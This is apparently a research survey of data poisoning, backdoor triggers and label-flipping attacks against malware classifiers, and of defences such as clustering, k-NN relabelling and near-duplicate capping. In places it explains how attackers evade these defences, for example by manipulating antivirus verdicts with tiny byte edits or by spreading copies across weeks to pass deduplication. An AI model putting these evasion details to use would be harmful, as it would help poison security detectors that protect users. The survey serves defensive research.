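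Suppose 100 of the poisoned files in the example had been clustered with 400 games. The cluster's average loss would be (100 × 1.20 + 400 × 0.06)/500 ≈ 0.29, well below the 0.80 of the in-house tools, so the defence would probably add it to the trusted data. The next classifier would then learn the trigger from those 100 files, which would lower the loss on any other cluster containing the trigger. Poisoned files in the largest cluster would be in the trusted data from the start.

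Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, tested how much the choice of values matters by changing only the values of a fixed set of trigger features. They used gradient boosting classifiers and a 1% poisoning rate on two collections of Windows files, EMBER 2018 and EMBER 2024. The table compares a trigger made of rare values with one made of values that occur together in benign files. In both cases, the poisoned files were benign files that resembled malware.

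| Trigger values | Attack success, 2018 data | Poison found, 2018 data | Attack success, 2024 data | Poison found, 2024 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Occurring together | 79.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 10.3% |

Attack success here is measured without filtering, and the detection results are for Isolation Forest. On the 2018 data, the stealthier trigger was somewhat weaker than the conspicuous one, which agrees with what Severi and colleagues found. On the 2024 data, it was almost as strong. Density clustering showed a smaller gap in detection between stealthy and conspicuous triggers. Across the two datasets, it found 27% to 44% of the poison for this trigger and for one made of values near the top of each feature's range, compared with 64% to 77% for two conspicuous triggers.

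Utomo and colleagues changed rows of feature values without building working programs. Having to build working programs would probably limit the values an attacker could choose. They also did not test the round-by-round scoring of Severi, Boboila and colleagues, which could catch poison that a single clustering pass misses. But that method scores whole clusters, so if the clusters mix poisoned and clean files, no cutoff would separate them well.

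An attacker who only wants to weaken a detector may not need a trigger. Kozák and Jureček used altered harmless programs, all correctly labelled. With 10% contamination by these programs, a detector caught 83.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 86.1% when the altered files were malware. The harmless programs came from eight different generator set-ups, so they probably share no single pattern that would draw them into one cluster.

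### Does poison use important features?

Clustering uses only a few important features because a trigger has to change the classifier's decision, and features the classifier ignores can't do that. Severi and colleagues' earlier experiments support this choice. Isolation Forest found every poisoned file with rare values when it used the 32 most important features, but only about 1% of the poisoned files when it used all the features. Poisoned files look like any others when compared across thousands of features, most of which are irrelevant to the trigger.

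An attacker can, however, build a trigger from features that are useful without being among the most important. Jigsaw Puzzle picks its trigger from 10,000 features by optimisation, and the triggers for its three main families contain between 20 and 30 of them. When Yang and colleagues trained MNTD on triggers made from the features most typical of benign apps, it performed poorly against Jigsaw Puzzle, because the attack isn't restricted to those features. They then let MNTD draw on all the features, but it still did little better than guessing. A filter that looks at 4 or 16 features could miss most of such a trigger. A family-specific trigger also needs less influence over the classifier as a whole, since the malware's own features help activate the backdoor.

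Keeping more features would cover more possible triggers, but it would also bring back the problem that Isolation Forest had with the full set.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Nested training trains an ensemble of classifiers and, without any clustering, filters out the training samples on which they disagree. The version in *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems* (Ho, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) is based on the observation that poisoned samples are unusually sensitive to noise in their features. A clean file has many features that point to the same answer, so small changes to some of them matter little, whereas the influence of a poisoned file depends more on the exact trigger.

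On EMBER data, their method raised the accuracy on malware with the trigger from 3.42% to 93.2%. Most of the image filters recovered much less accuracy, although the attack settings differed. It is unclear how well the method would work against triggers like Jigsaw Puzzle's. Training many classifiers also takes more computing time than running one outlier detector, which matters to a company that retrains often.

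*Make Data Reliable* (2022) proposed another way to clean malware datasets, using explanations of a classifier's decisions. Severi and colleagues used the same kind of explanation to choose the features for their attacks.

Ho and colleagues also found that malware with the trigger often got past an unpoisoned classifier. Its accuracy on such files was 3.57%, and nested training again raised it to 93.2%. The trigger consists of values that push a classifier towards a "benign" label, so adding it to malware is an evasion attack even without poisoning. Removing every poisoned sample from the training data would not help with such files, and a reported attack success rate can include a good deal of ordinary evasion. Utomo and colleagues dealt with this by counting only triggered malware that a clean classifier had caught.

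### Repairing the trained classifier

A company that buys a finished classifier may never see the training data, but it can still try to remove a backdoor from the classifier itself. *Selective Amnesia* (2022) does this for neural networks by making the network forget what it has learned and then retraining it on the main task with clean data. On three image datasets, it removed backdoors and preserved accuracy using clean data equal to 0.1% of the training set for forgetting and 10% for relearning. It did not match those results when Severi, Boboila and colleagues tried it on security data.

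Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, developed a repair method specifically for malware classifiers. It looks for the neurons that carry the backdoor:

1. Train a new network on a small clean dataset while pushing its internal activity to match that of the suspect network.
2. Note which neurons change most during this training. These are the ones most likely to be involved in the backdoor.
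3. Add random noise to the suspect network's weights, so that it has to relearn part of its task.
4. Train the suspect network on the clean data. In alternate steps, reverse the updates for the neurons identified in step 2, so that they unlearn while the others learn.

The researchers tested the defence against Jigsaw Puzzle and Severi and colleagues' attack on Windows files, with four amounts of poison between 0.5% and 5%. The clean data was equal in size to 10% of the training set.

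| Attack | Attack success before | After PBP | Accuracy on clean files before | After PBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any malware, Windows | 98.8–99.4% | 15.4–17.8% | 98.9–99.0% | 96.4–96.6% |
| One family, Android | 82.9–99.9% | 0.9–13.3% | 98.5–98.6% | 96.6–96.9% |

Five other methods of retraining on clean data left attack success on the Windows files above 99%. Some of them worked against Jigsaw Puzzle, particularly when there was more poison, even though that attack was the hardest for MNTD to detect.

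Nguyen and colleagues write in their abstract that PBP needs only 1% of the training data to cut attack success from 100% to almost nothing. That result, from 983 samples, is for the Jigsaw Puzzle attack alone. The Windows result is harder to interpret because a clean classifier already missed up to 90% of some triggered files. PBP brought the figure well below that, so it did more than remove the backdoor, as the repaired classifier flagged more of these files than an unpoisoned one did.

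The researchers attribute the lost accuracy to benign files that the repaired network classifies as malicious. Half of the Windows test set was benign, so a drop of about 2.4 points in accuracy would mean a rise of almost 5 points in the false positive rate. On the Android data, 20 more passes of ordinary training recovered some of the loss, bringing accuracy to between 97.5% and 98.2% while attack success stayed at or below 8.3%.

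PBP also needs clean data, which the cluster-scoring defence does not. Nguyen and colleagues left to future work the question of how PBP is affected if that data contains poison. Because PBP works on neurons, it can't repair the gradient boosting classifiers that are common in malware detection. The cluster-scoring defence suits those classifiers well but requires access to the training data.

Many companies fall between the two cases, because they already have a classifier that may be poisoned and are about to retrain it on new files. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues studied how to find backdoor samples at that point in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*. This setting is harder for any filter that relies on the existing classifier, because a classifier that has already learned the trigger won't flag the new poisoned files as unusual.

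## False labels from antivirus services

Companies that take their labels from antivirus engines can get false ones even if nobody tampers with their systems. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that an outsider can make engines give wrong verdicts on chosen files, which other people then download as training data. The attacker thus flips labels without editing them directly.

### Two ways of reading a file

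Antivirus engines still rely heavily on signatures, short byte patterns taken from known malware, and flag any file that contains one. A learned detector uses measurements of the whole file, such as how often each byte value occurs or which functions the program imports. A tiny edit can therefore add or remove a signature while leaving these measurements almost the same.

Suppose someone changes nine bytes of a million-byte malicious program. An antivirus engine whose signature covered those bytes no longer recognises the file. But a detector whose features are the frequencies of the 256 possible byte values gets almost the same input, because no frequency changes by more than 0.0009 percentage points. If the engine's verdict becomes the training label, the training set gains a file with the features of malware and the label "benign".

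Collecting many verdicts doesn't eliminate false labels, because the collector usually adds no judgement of its own. VirusTotal's *How it works* describes the company as "an aggregator of information".

### AndroVenom

Lan and colleagues posted the first version of their Android study in March 2025. Their method, AndroVenom, adds an inactive fragment of known malware to a harmless app, in a place that common feature extractors skip. Antivirus engines recognise the fragment and flag the app, but its extracted features don't change.

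The researchers uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. At least one engine flagged each app, and on average 13 of 62 did. As a control, they uploaded 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and rebuilt without adding anything, and no engine flagged any of them. They then had VirusTotal delete the 160 apps, and simulated the poisoning itself to avoid adding more false data to a public source.

In one experiment, Lan and colleagues simulated an attacker who wanted malware detectors to block TikTok. They trained five detectors on about 33,000 apps, plus a few near-copies of TikTok with slightly different feature values, labelled "malicious". Five near-copies, or 0.015% of the training set, made four of the detectors block TikTok in all ten training runs, and the fifth in eight of the ten. The detectors caught about as much malware as they did without the near-copies.

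These results are for detectors set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless apps. At a rate of 0.1%, five near-copies never worked against two of the detectors, and even 1,000 failed against one of those, a support vector machine. TikTok was the only target, so the results don't show how much the number of near-copies needed varies between apps.

### Thirteen engines and eight detectors

AndroVenom depends on knowing which parts of an app the detector ignores, and it can only make harmless apps look malicious. *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, published in September 2026 by Jieshuai Yang, Zhi Wang and colleagues, presents Bi-Iocane, a method for Windows programs that needs no knowledge of the detector and also makes antivirus engines label malware as benign.

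The researchers ran 13 antivirus engines on their own machines. By changing about nine bytes in a million, Bi-Iocane caused the engines to label an average of 91% of malware as benign. It also caused 10 of the 13 engines to label harmless programs as malicious, with a success rate of 86% on those 10.

They then tested the effect on eight detectors that used six kinds of features in total. The data consisted of 241,070 Windows files, 70% of them for training. Before the poisoning, every detector correctly classified all 60 targets, half of which were malicious and half harmless. For each target, the researchers added between 5 and 100 near-copies with false labels, retrained the detectors, and checked whether they misclassified the unaltered target.

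The table shows the average attack success rate with labels from Microsoft Defender alone and from all 13 engines together. In the combined setting, a file counted as benign only if no engine flagged it.

| Near-copies per target | Poison for all 60 targets, share of training data | Success, Defender labels | Success, 13-engine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22% | 64.58% | 56.25% |
| 10 | 0.40% | 79.79% | 70.42% |
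| 25 | 0.96% | 90.63% | 82.08% |
| 50 | 1.87% | 94.79% | 83.33% |
| 100 | 3.71% | 97.92% | 92.08% |

The researchers describe the largest dose as 0.06% of the training data per target, but the 92.08% figure comes from a training set in which 3.71% of the files were poisoned. The 0.06% figure still fairly describes an attack on a single program. When they poisoned the data for one target at a time, first the ransomware WannaCry and then a component of Kaspersky's antivirus product, 100 near-copies fooled all eight detectors.

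Ordinary testing would hardly have revealed the attack. The detectors' average F1 was 97.43% without poison and never fell below 97.28% with it.

The results on VirusTotal itself were weaker. Altering 30 harmless programs raised the average number of engines flagging them from 0 to 25.9. Altering 30 malicious programs lowered the average from 52.4 to 29.4, which is still far too many for a "benign" label. Passing malware off as benign has therefore worked only against the 13 engines in the laboratory. The experiments also assume that the detector's maker collects the attacker's files.

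### Six defences

The researchers tried six defences against the largest dose. Five delete the most suspicious 5% of each class. The sixth, DPA, splits the data into five parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote.

| Defence | What it looks for | Success left, 13-engine labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.08% |
| Spectral signatures | Samples far along the main direction of variation | 86.67% |
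| DPA | Nothing; it outvotes the poison | 86.38% |
| Sphere and slab filters | Samples far from their class centre | 86.19% |
| SCAn | Classes that split into two distinct groups | 84.29% |
| Beatrix | Unusual correlations between internal features | 83.10% |
| Loss-based filter | Samples with an abnormal training loss | 82.14% |

Averages recalculated from the individual detectors' results differ from these by up to 1.5 points, but the ranking stays the same. With Defender's labels, attack success was still between 88.54% and 93.13% after the defences were applied. The best single result came from the loss-based filter, which reduced attack success from 100% to 55% on a detector that treats programs as images.

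The filters removed 5% of each class, or roughly 4,400 files. Each class contained about 3,000 poisoned files, so the filters could have removed them all. Even a perfect filter would have deleted about 1,400 clean files per class, and these filters probably deleted many more, since most of the attack survived.

They probably failed because poisoned samples that sit close together don't look unusual, as Koh and colleagues had found. DPA has a different weakness. Its vote is safe only if at least three of the five parts contain no poison, but spreading 100 copies at random puts about 20 in each.

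The researchers did not test k-NN relabelling.

### Why a neighbour vote should fail

Paudice and colleagues proposed a rule that gives a sample the label that most of its k nearest neighbours have. The rule's likely performance against near-copies can be calculated, but nobody has measured it.

Take k = 10, which Paudice and colleagues used when they compared thresholds, and a simple majority. Suppose that *m* near-copies of one program share a false label, with *m* no larger than 10. They are closer to one another than to any other file, and all the other files nearby have correct labels. A copy doesn't vote on itself, so the false votes out of ten are:

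- for each copy: *m* − 1
- for a genuine file right beside the copies: *m*

A copy keeps its false label if at least six of its neighbours have the same label, which requires seven copies in total. Six copies are enough to change the genuine file's correct label to the false one.

Suppose a training set contains seven falsely labelled copies of a program and three genuine versions with the correct label. Among the other nine samples, each copy has six neighbours with the false label and three with the correct one, so it keeps its false label. Each genuine version has seven neighbours with the false label and two with the correct one, so the filter relabels it, and the number of false labels rises from seven to ten. A filter that deletes samples would remove the three genuine versions instead.

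Raising the threshold η, the share of neighbours that must agree before a label changes, protects the genuine files but lets smaller groups of copies survive:

| Threshold η | Copies needed to keep their own false labels | Copies needed to overturn a correct label beside them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 10 |

A larger k would outvote 100 copies only if it were at least 199, and a k that large would put most malware families at risk of being relabelled as benign. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) found 6,787 families in its collection of recent malware, and 4,249 of them had fewer than ten files.

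By this derivation, relabelling would still work against five copies, the smallest dose in both studies, because each copy would have only four others voting with it and would be outvoted. But an attacker can get past that by adding two more copies. Paudice and colleagues left attack points that work together for future work.

The closest experiment tested deletion. Lan and colleagues filtered a training set containing 100 near-copies of TikTok with Deep k-NN, a method from image research that removes samples whose labels differ from their neighbours'. The table shows the results with false positives limited to 1%. "Malware caught" is the share of malicious test apps that the detector flagged.

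| Detector | TikTok blocked, no filter | k = 3 | k = 11 | Malware caught, no filter | k = 3 | k = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin features, support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 90% | 92.2% | 91.7% | 90.3% |
| Drebin features, gradient boosting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.4% | 95.3% | 92.8% |
| Drebin features, neural network | 70% | 100% | 100% | 91.4% | 91.1% | 90.5% |
| MaMaDroid features, random forest | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84.6% | 80.7% | 67.9% |
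| MalScan features, random forest | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88.4% | 83.3% | 77.3% |

The researchers think the filter failed because the copies are close together and all carry the same false label, the same mechanism as in the derivation. With false positives limited to 0.1%, the filter did protect TikTok in some cases, but it greatly reduced malware detection. With MalScan features and k = 3, for example, the attack stopped working, but the share of malware caught fell from 62.6% to 15.2%.

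Deep k-NN did better in some settings when the false labels were assigned to randomly chosen apps. With 10% poison, k = 11 and the stricter limit, it raised the neural network's malware detection rate by 20 percentage points but lowered gradient boosting's by about as much.

### Grouping near-copies

Similarity may be more useful for counting similar files than for letting them vote on a label. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* proposes that developers identify groups of very similar files and limit either the number they train on or the weight each file gets, but it does not test this. With a limit of *c*, each file in a group of *n* files would get the weight *c*/*n* if *n* is greater than *c*. With a limit of one, 100 mislabelled copies would together count as one file.

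The limit would have to be low, because five copies per target gave Bi-Iocane a 56% success rate and were enough for AndroVenom to get TikTok blocked. Neither study tried fewer, so the harm from one or two copies is unknown.

A cap could also make the neighbour vote work again. If the developer keeps at most three files from each group before voting, at most two of a falsely labelled copy's ten neighbours can come from its own group. The other eight can then correct its label even at a threshold of 0.8, provided their own labels are right. Grouping might also help DPA. If all the near-copies went into one of the five parts, the poison for a target would reach only one classifier, and the other four could outvote it.

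Developers already remove near-copies for other reasons. Joyce and colleagues compared files by TLSH, a fuzzy hash, which stays similar for similar files, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely when one byte changes. They discarded any file within a TLSH distance of 30 of one they had already chosen from the same week. An attacker could get around this by sending one copy a week, which would allow up to 52 copies into the researchers' 52-week training set. The rule also ignores which label is right, so it may keep a falsely labelled copy and discard the genuine file.

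A cap on near-duplicates also removes unpoisoned data. *Better Call Graphs* (2025) reports that about 40% of the apps in two Android datasets were duplicates or repackaged versions of others. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) reports that in Malimg, a collection of malware converted into images, the 142 samples of one family form a single group of near-duplicates. A cap of three would discard 139 of them.

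That loss may matter less than it seems. *Better Call Graphs* reports that removing duplicates lowered classifiers' scores by up to 18.5%, but the earlier scores were too high because the same app could appear in both the training and test data. Developers should therefore use test data that shares no apps with the training data when they measure how much a cap lowers scores.

Some unrelated files will end up in the same group by chance. Joyce and colleagues cite a false match rate of 0.00181% for their TLSH limit. If that rate held for every pair of files, a new file compared with 50,000 others would match about one of them by accident.

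Attackers can also try to make their copies too different to group. *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (2025) concludes that no fuzzy hash copes well with evasion. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), more than half of a set of altered malware got past three fuzzy-hash defences that wrongly flagged 1% of clean files, even though the defences had the originals on record. But poison for a particular target has to stay close to that target in the detector's feature space to change the verdict, so grouping files by the detector's features would be harder to escape than grouping them by their bytes.

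Groups that contain both labels are worth checking in any case. Lan and colleagues suggest looking for samples with almost identical features and conflicting labels. Such conflicts also arise without an attacker. The audit of image benchmarks found 19 programs that the MaleX dataset listed as both malware and benign, few enough for an analyst to check by hand.

### False labels on many different files

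A cap does little against poison made from many different programs. Košťál and Jureček released a collection of this kind in May 2026. It contains 44,347 altered Windows malware files sorted by family and 33,596 sorted by type, with at most one altered version of each original.

The researchers added some of these files to the training data of a gradient boosting classifier that uses EMBER's features. They varied the dose from 0.1% to 20% and the share of added files with a false "benign" label from none to all. Evasion rose from 26.1% to 92.8% when they used the family collection at a dose of 0.5% and mislabelled every added file. The classifier's F1 on ordinary test data stayed at 0.996.

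The same files helped when their labels were right. Evasion generally fell below 26.1% if no more than a tenth of the added files were mislabelled, and rose at every dose if a fifth or more were. This is one reason to prefer relabelling to deletion, since a filter that corrected nine in ten of the false labels would leave a mixture that strengthens the classifier, whereas one that deleted those files would leave only the mislabelled tenth.

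The size of the increase may not carry over to other data. The family collection covers only 17 families with many similar files, and a classifier trained on its clean version caught 27.5% of the malware in the type collection. In the more varied type collection, 72.9% of the altered files evaded the classifier before any poisoning, so there was less room for an increase. The researchers also assigned the false labels themselves, to imitate a labelling system fooled by the altered files, rather than taking them from antivirus engines.

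### Stricter rules for accepting a label

Developers can also accept verdicts more selectively. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file malicious only if at least five engines with no known business ties to each other flagged it. They labelled it benign only if no engine flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after its first upload, and discarded files that met neither condition. The wait mattered because 6,315 malicious files that no engine had flagged at first had at least five detections later.

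Under this rule, Bi-Iocane's altered malware would have kept its correct label on VirusTotal, since 29 engines on average still flagged it. But the altered harmless programs averaged 26 detections, so they would probably have counted as malicious.

Waiting can also make a false "malicious" verdict look more credible, because some engines copy others. Kaspersky Lab (2015) says that in 2010 it uploaded 20 harmless files to VirusTotal to show that companies were blocking files only because a competitor had. According to a Reuters account quoted by the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2015), as many as 14 companies declared ten such files dangerous within a week and a half. Boris Sharov, chief executive of the Russian antivirus company Dr.Web, told the site that in a similar experiment, seven products flagged Dr.Web's slightly modified clean files at first, and half of all products did so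 a week later.

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* recommends running a program in a sealed environment or having a person examine it if engines disagree about it, if the number of engines flagging it is close to the threshold, or if its label changes suddenly. Harmless programs that 26 of about 70 engines flag would qualify.

Expert labels avoid the engines' shared mistakes, but few exist. *AndroTruth* takes its labels from technical reports by specialists and contains 8,172 Android samples from 2016 to 2025, about as many as Joyce and colleagues collected every two weeks.

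## Which feature space and which trusted examples

A similarity-based filter depends on the feature space in which it compares samples and on the samples it trusts. The best-controlled tests of both choices use images. Some of their findings should hold for files and network traffic, but others rely on advantages that only images have.

### Voting in a network's last layer

Two photographs of dogs can differ in every pixel, so image filters rarely compare pixels. They pass each image through a neural network and compare the values in the network's last hidden layer, where similar images usually lie close together. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, applied Wilson's 1972 rule in this space. Their filter, Deep k-NN, deletes a training image if its label isn't the most common among its k nearest neighbours.

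The defence targets a type of clean-label poisoning. The attacker alters photographs of frogs so slightly that people still see frogs, but the network places them beside one particular photograph of an aeroplane in feature space. A classifier trained on them learns to treat that region as "frog" and misclassifies the aeroplane. The poisoned frogs are correctly labelled, but most of their neighbours are aeroplanes, so the neighbours outvote the "frog" label.

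If the attacker adds *n* poisoned images, they cannot be a majority of one another's *k* nearest neighbours when *k* is above 2*n*. Peri and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. With *k* = 5,000, the filter removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones. Against a more elaborate attack, repeated 102 times on a set of 500 images, it removed all 510 poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean ones.

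These conditions favoured the defender because the researchers trained the feature network on clean images only, and both attacks worked by placing poison near the target. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which presents a later attack of the same kind, reports that stopping it completely required k above 150 and removed more than 70 images, 45 of them clean. The vote usually failed when the poisoned images outnumbered the target's own class.

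Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the size of the largest class, but that range doesn't suit malware detection. In CIFAR-10, it is 10% to 20% of the data. In a malware training set with 5,000 benign and 5,000 malicious files, twice the class size is the whole set. Each file would have 4,999 neighbours with its own label and 5,000 with the other, so the filter would delete everything.

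They also suggest copying the images of a rare class until it is as large as the others. Malware makes up 4.3% of the Drebin collection, so each malicious app would appear about 22 times. With k = 5, all of each one's nearest neighbours would be copies of itself, and the filter could never flag a "malicious" label as wrong.

### One test in three feature spaces

Most defenders have no network trained on clean labels, so they take features from a classifier trained on the suspect data. Dey and Islam (2026) measured the effect of this in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, using FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes the labels but not the images. When FLIP changes 1,500 of CIFAR-10's labels, the resulting classifier classifies 99.7% of truck photographs with the trigger as deer.

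Their neighbour test scores each image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label. The table shows the test's AUC (0.5 is guessing) in different feature spaces for an attack that makes the classifier label dogs as cats.

| Network that supplies the features | Labels used to train it | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier under attack | Poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a general image network | None | 0.967 |
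| The same type of classifier | Correct labels | 0.995 |

The classifier trained on poisoned labels learned to treat certain dogs as cats, so its features place those dogs near cats, whose labels match the false one. The classifier trained on correct labels is only a control, since a defender with correct labels has nothing to filter. Its score shows that a classifier's features work very well for this test unless the classifier learned them from poisoned labels.

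Training loss has the same weakness. A filter based on the poisoned classifier's loss reached an AUC of only 0.757 on the same attack. Differential Training, the relabelling method for Android apps, also relies on losses from networks trained on the suspect labels, but it uses the whole loss history, which contains more information than a single value.

Changing the feature space only helps filters that compare a sample with its label. Activation clustering doesn't make that comparison, and its AUC within the "cat" class fell from 0.903 on the poisoned classifier's features to 0.122 on DINOv2's, because DINOv2 hasn't learned the trigger.

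Some neighbour filters for malware detection already use feature spaces that don't depend on labels. Paudice and colleagues, for example, compared raw feature values. But k-NN relabelling still did badly in Taheri and colleagues' Android tests, so the space must also group similar samples together. DINOv2 does this unusually well for CIFAR-10. A neighbour vote on its features classifies 96.3% of the images correctly, although its developers didn't train it on that dataset's labels. Dey and Islam name this unusually good grouping as the first limitation they would raise, and they didn't test unfamiliar kinds of data.

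### Clean data lost, and the retrained classifier

Dey and Islam also tried a filter based on class centres in DINOv2's feature space. It estimates each centre, drops the 20% of the class farthest from it and calculates the centre again. If *f* is an image's row of features, *y* its label and μ*c* the centre of class *c*, the score is

score = max*c* ⟨*f*, μ*c*⟩ − ⟨*f*, μ*y*⟩.

An image labelled "cat" with a similarity of 0.7 to the dog centre and 0.5 to the cat centre scores 0.2. An image closest to its own class centre scores 0.

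Dey and Islam compared this filter with SPECTRE, which the FLIP paper recommends. SPECTRE removes the samples in each class that look most unusual in the poisoned classifier's features. After filtering, they retrained the classifier on the remaining images.

| Attack | Filter | Images deleted | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks as deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
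| Trucks as deer | Class centres | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs as cats | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs as cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs as cats | Class centres | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

A classifier trained on correct labels reaches 92.6% accuracy and still mistakes 6.1% of the dogs with the trigger for cats, so no filter could be expected to bring attack success to zero. Only 1,500 images were mislabelled, so at least 1,481 of the images the centre filter deleted in the truck attack, and 1,228 in the dog attack, were correctly labelled.

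To compare costs fairly, Dey and Islam counted the clean images each filter deleted in order to catch 90% of the poison.

| Filter | Trucks as deer | Dogs as cats |
|---|---|---|
| Class centres, DINOv2 features | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | Never reached 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | Never reached 90% |
| Training loss | 14,382 | 29,393 |

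A real defender couldn't stop at exactly 90%, because that requires knowing which images are poisoned. SPECTRE would also do much better if it were given the class to search. With that information, it caught 82.8% of the poisoned images in the dog attack but also discarded 1,739 clean ones.

The dog attack was harder to clean up because DINOv2 already places some dogs close to cats. Dey and Islam counted the images of one class that had at least half of their neighbours in another, and found 265 dogs among the cats but no trucks among the deer. The counts in two further attacks were 72 and 82, and about 24% of the attack survived in each of the three cases with a nonzero count. They tested only one pair of classes with a count of zero. The equivalent for a malware detector would be malicious files whose neighbours are mostly benign, which is what camouflage is meant to achieve.

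### Better detection, worse classifier

Researchers usually compare filters by AUC, but the filter with the higher AUC can produce a less secure classifier. In the following test, every filter used DINOv2 features and deleted 2,728 images from the dog attack's training set.

| Filter | AUC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour test with a finer score | 0.971 | 56.9% |
| Neighbour test | 0.967 | 53.6% |
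| Confident learning | 0.959 | 67.3% |
| Class centres | 0.951 | 25.7% |

AUC measures how well a filter ranks all 50,000 images, but a defender deletes only those at the top of the ranking. The area under the precision-recall curve gives more weight to the top. By that measure the centre filter was well ahead, but the two neighbour tests were still in the wrong order.

Wang and colleagues evaluated MalWhiteout, which is based on confident learning, partly by how many wrong labels it corrected. That count doesn't measure how much of an attack would survive, so malware researchers should also retrain the detector and measure attack success on the attacker's targets.

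### An attacker who knows the filter

Dey and Islam then gave the attacker the defender's scoring program. The attacker could flip only labels that would get a low score. When the attacker targeted the centre filter, which had done best against ordinary attacks, the filter found 1.4% of the flips in the dog attack, while the simple neighbour test found 58.5% of the same flips.

The neighbour test is harder to evade partly because, with 20 neighbours, it can give only 21 different scores, so small adjustments don't help the attacker. At the same level of concealment, the attacker could place 579 flips below the centre filter's limit but only five below the neighbour test's.

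This advantage almost disappeared after retraining. Dey and Islam had the attacker target one filter, then used either that filter or the other to delete 5% of the data. When the attacker targeted the centre filter, attack success was 24.2% with that filter and 22.2% with the neighbour test, a difference too small to distinguish with three training runs. When the attacker targeted the neighbour test, attack success was 15.8% with the centre filter and 13.8% with the neighbour test.

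Filtering lowered attack success by only four to five points in these tests. Restricting the attacks to keep them hidden lowered it more, since even without filtering the restricted attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the unrestricted attack. A stronger attacker could choose the new labels to get past the filter, which Dey and Islam didn't allow. Malware authors, unlike the attacker in this study, can also alter the file itself and so move it within the feature space.

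### Label-free spaces for files and traffic

A network trained to reconstruct files' features could provide a feature space for malware without using malicious or benign labels. *Self-Supervised Representations for Binary Program Clustering* (Mocko and Chudá, 2026) tested several such networks on two collections of Windows files. One method, VIME, randomly replaces some of a file's feature values and trains a network to identify which values changed and recover the originals.

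They grouped the files into clusters and measured homogeneity, the share of uncertainty about a file's class removed by knowing its cluster. On EMBER, the best label-free method in the main comparison reached 67%, against 96% for a network trained with correct labels. On BODMAS, a smaller collection, the figures were 87% and 99%. A refined version of VIME improved on the original by 2.7% to 5.8%, which still leaves a wide gap on EMBER.

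Because half of the labelled EMBER files are malicious, the 67% figure implies that between 6% and 16% of files are in clusters where most files belong to the other class. The 96% figure implies between 0.4% and 2%. A filter that flagged every file whose class differed from its cluster's majority would raise that many false alarms even without an attack. If 1% of the files were poisoned, the 67% case would produce at least six false alarms for each poisoned file.

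Prasad and Chawla (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection*, found a similar gap. On average, 79% of a file's 100 nearest neighbours shared its label in a space built without labels, compared with 94.5% in a space learned from the labels. With a gradient boosting model, the share rose from 72% to 98% when the model's input included the name of each file's malware family. Only malware has a family name, so the name reveals the label, and a filter that used this space would be checking the labels against themselves.

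Another option is to train the network on older files whose labels have had years to settle. This would be closer to the control with correct labels than to DINOv2, but malware changes, and an attack that went unnoticed in the old data would affect the resulting feature space. A defender could also use features recorded while a program runs, since padding a file with unused code doesn't change what the program does.

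Network traffic is harder, because most of it is encrypted. *ProtoTab* (2026) took neural networks trained on unlabelled traffic, froze them and used their features to classify connections. Two earlier networks reached F1 scores of 4.6% and 22.9% on one dataset. The paper's own method did best on both of its datasets, but scored only 42.7% and 51.3%. *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* (2026) improved frozen features by also training on matching views of the same traffic. Neither study looked for poison, but a neighbour test would probably do poorly in a feature space that separates the classes so badly.

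### Poison in the trusted set

A filter with a good feature space still needs trusted examples to compare samples with. KuafuDet uses the apps its own classifier is most confident about, and the cluster-scoring defence for clean-label backdoors uses the largest cluster of benign files. Many image defences assume that a clean set is available. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five of these defences with poisoned images added to the supposedly clean set.

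| Defence | Measure | Poison in the clean set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poison found | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | AUC | 10 of 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| I-BAU | Attack success | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| MW-Net | Accuracy | 20 of 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% |

Zeng and colleagues describe this as a dramatic deterioration with less than 1% poison. This is true of I-BAU and nearly true of two other defences, but Neural Cleanse deteriorated that much only at 3%. MW-Net, which defends against random label flips, still beat ordinary training (70.0%) when a fifth of its clean set was mislabelled.

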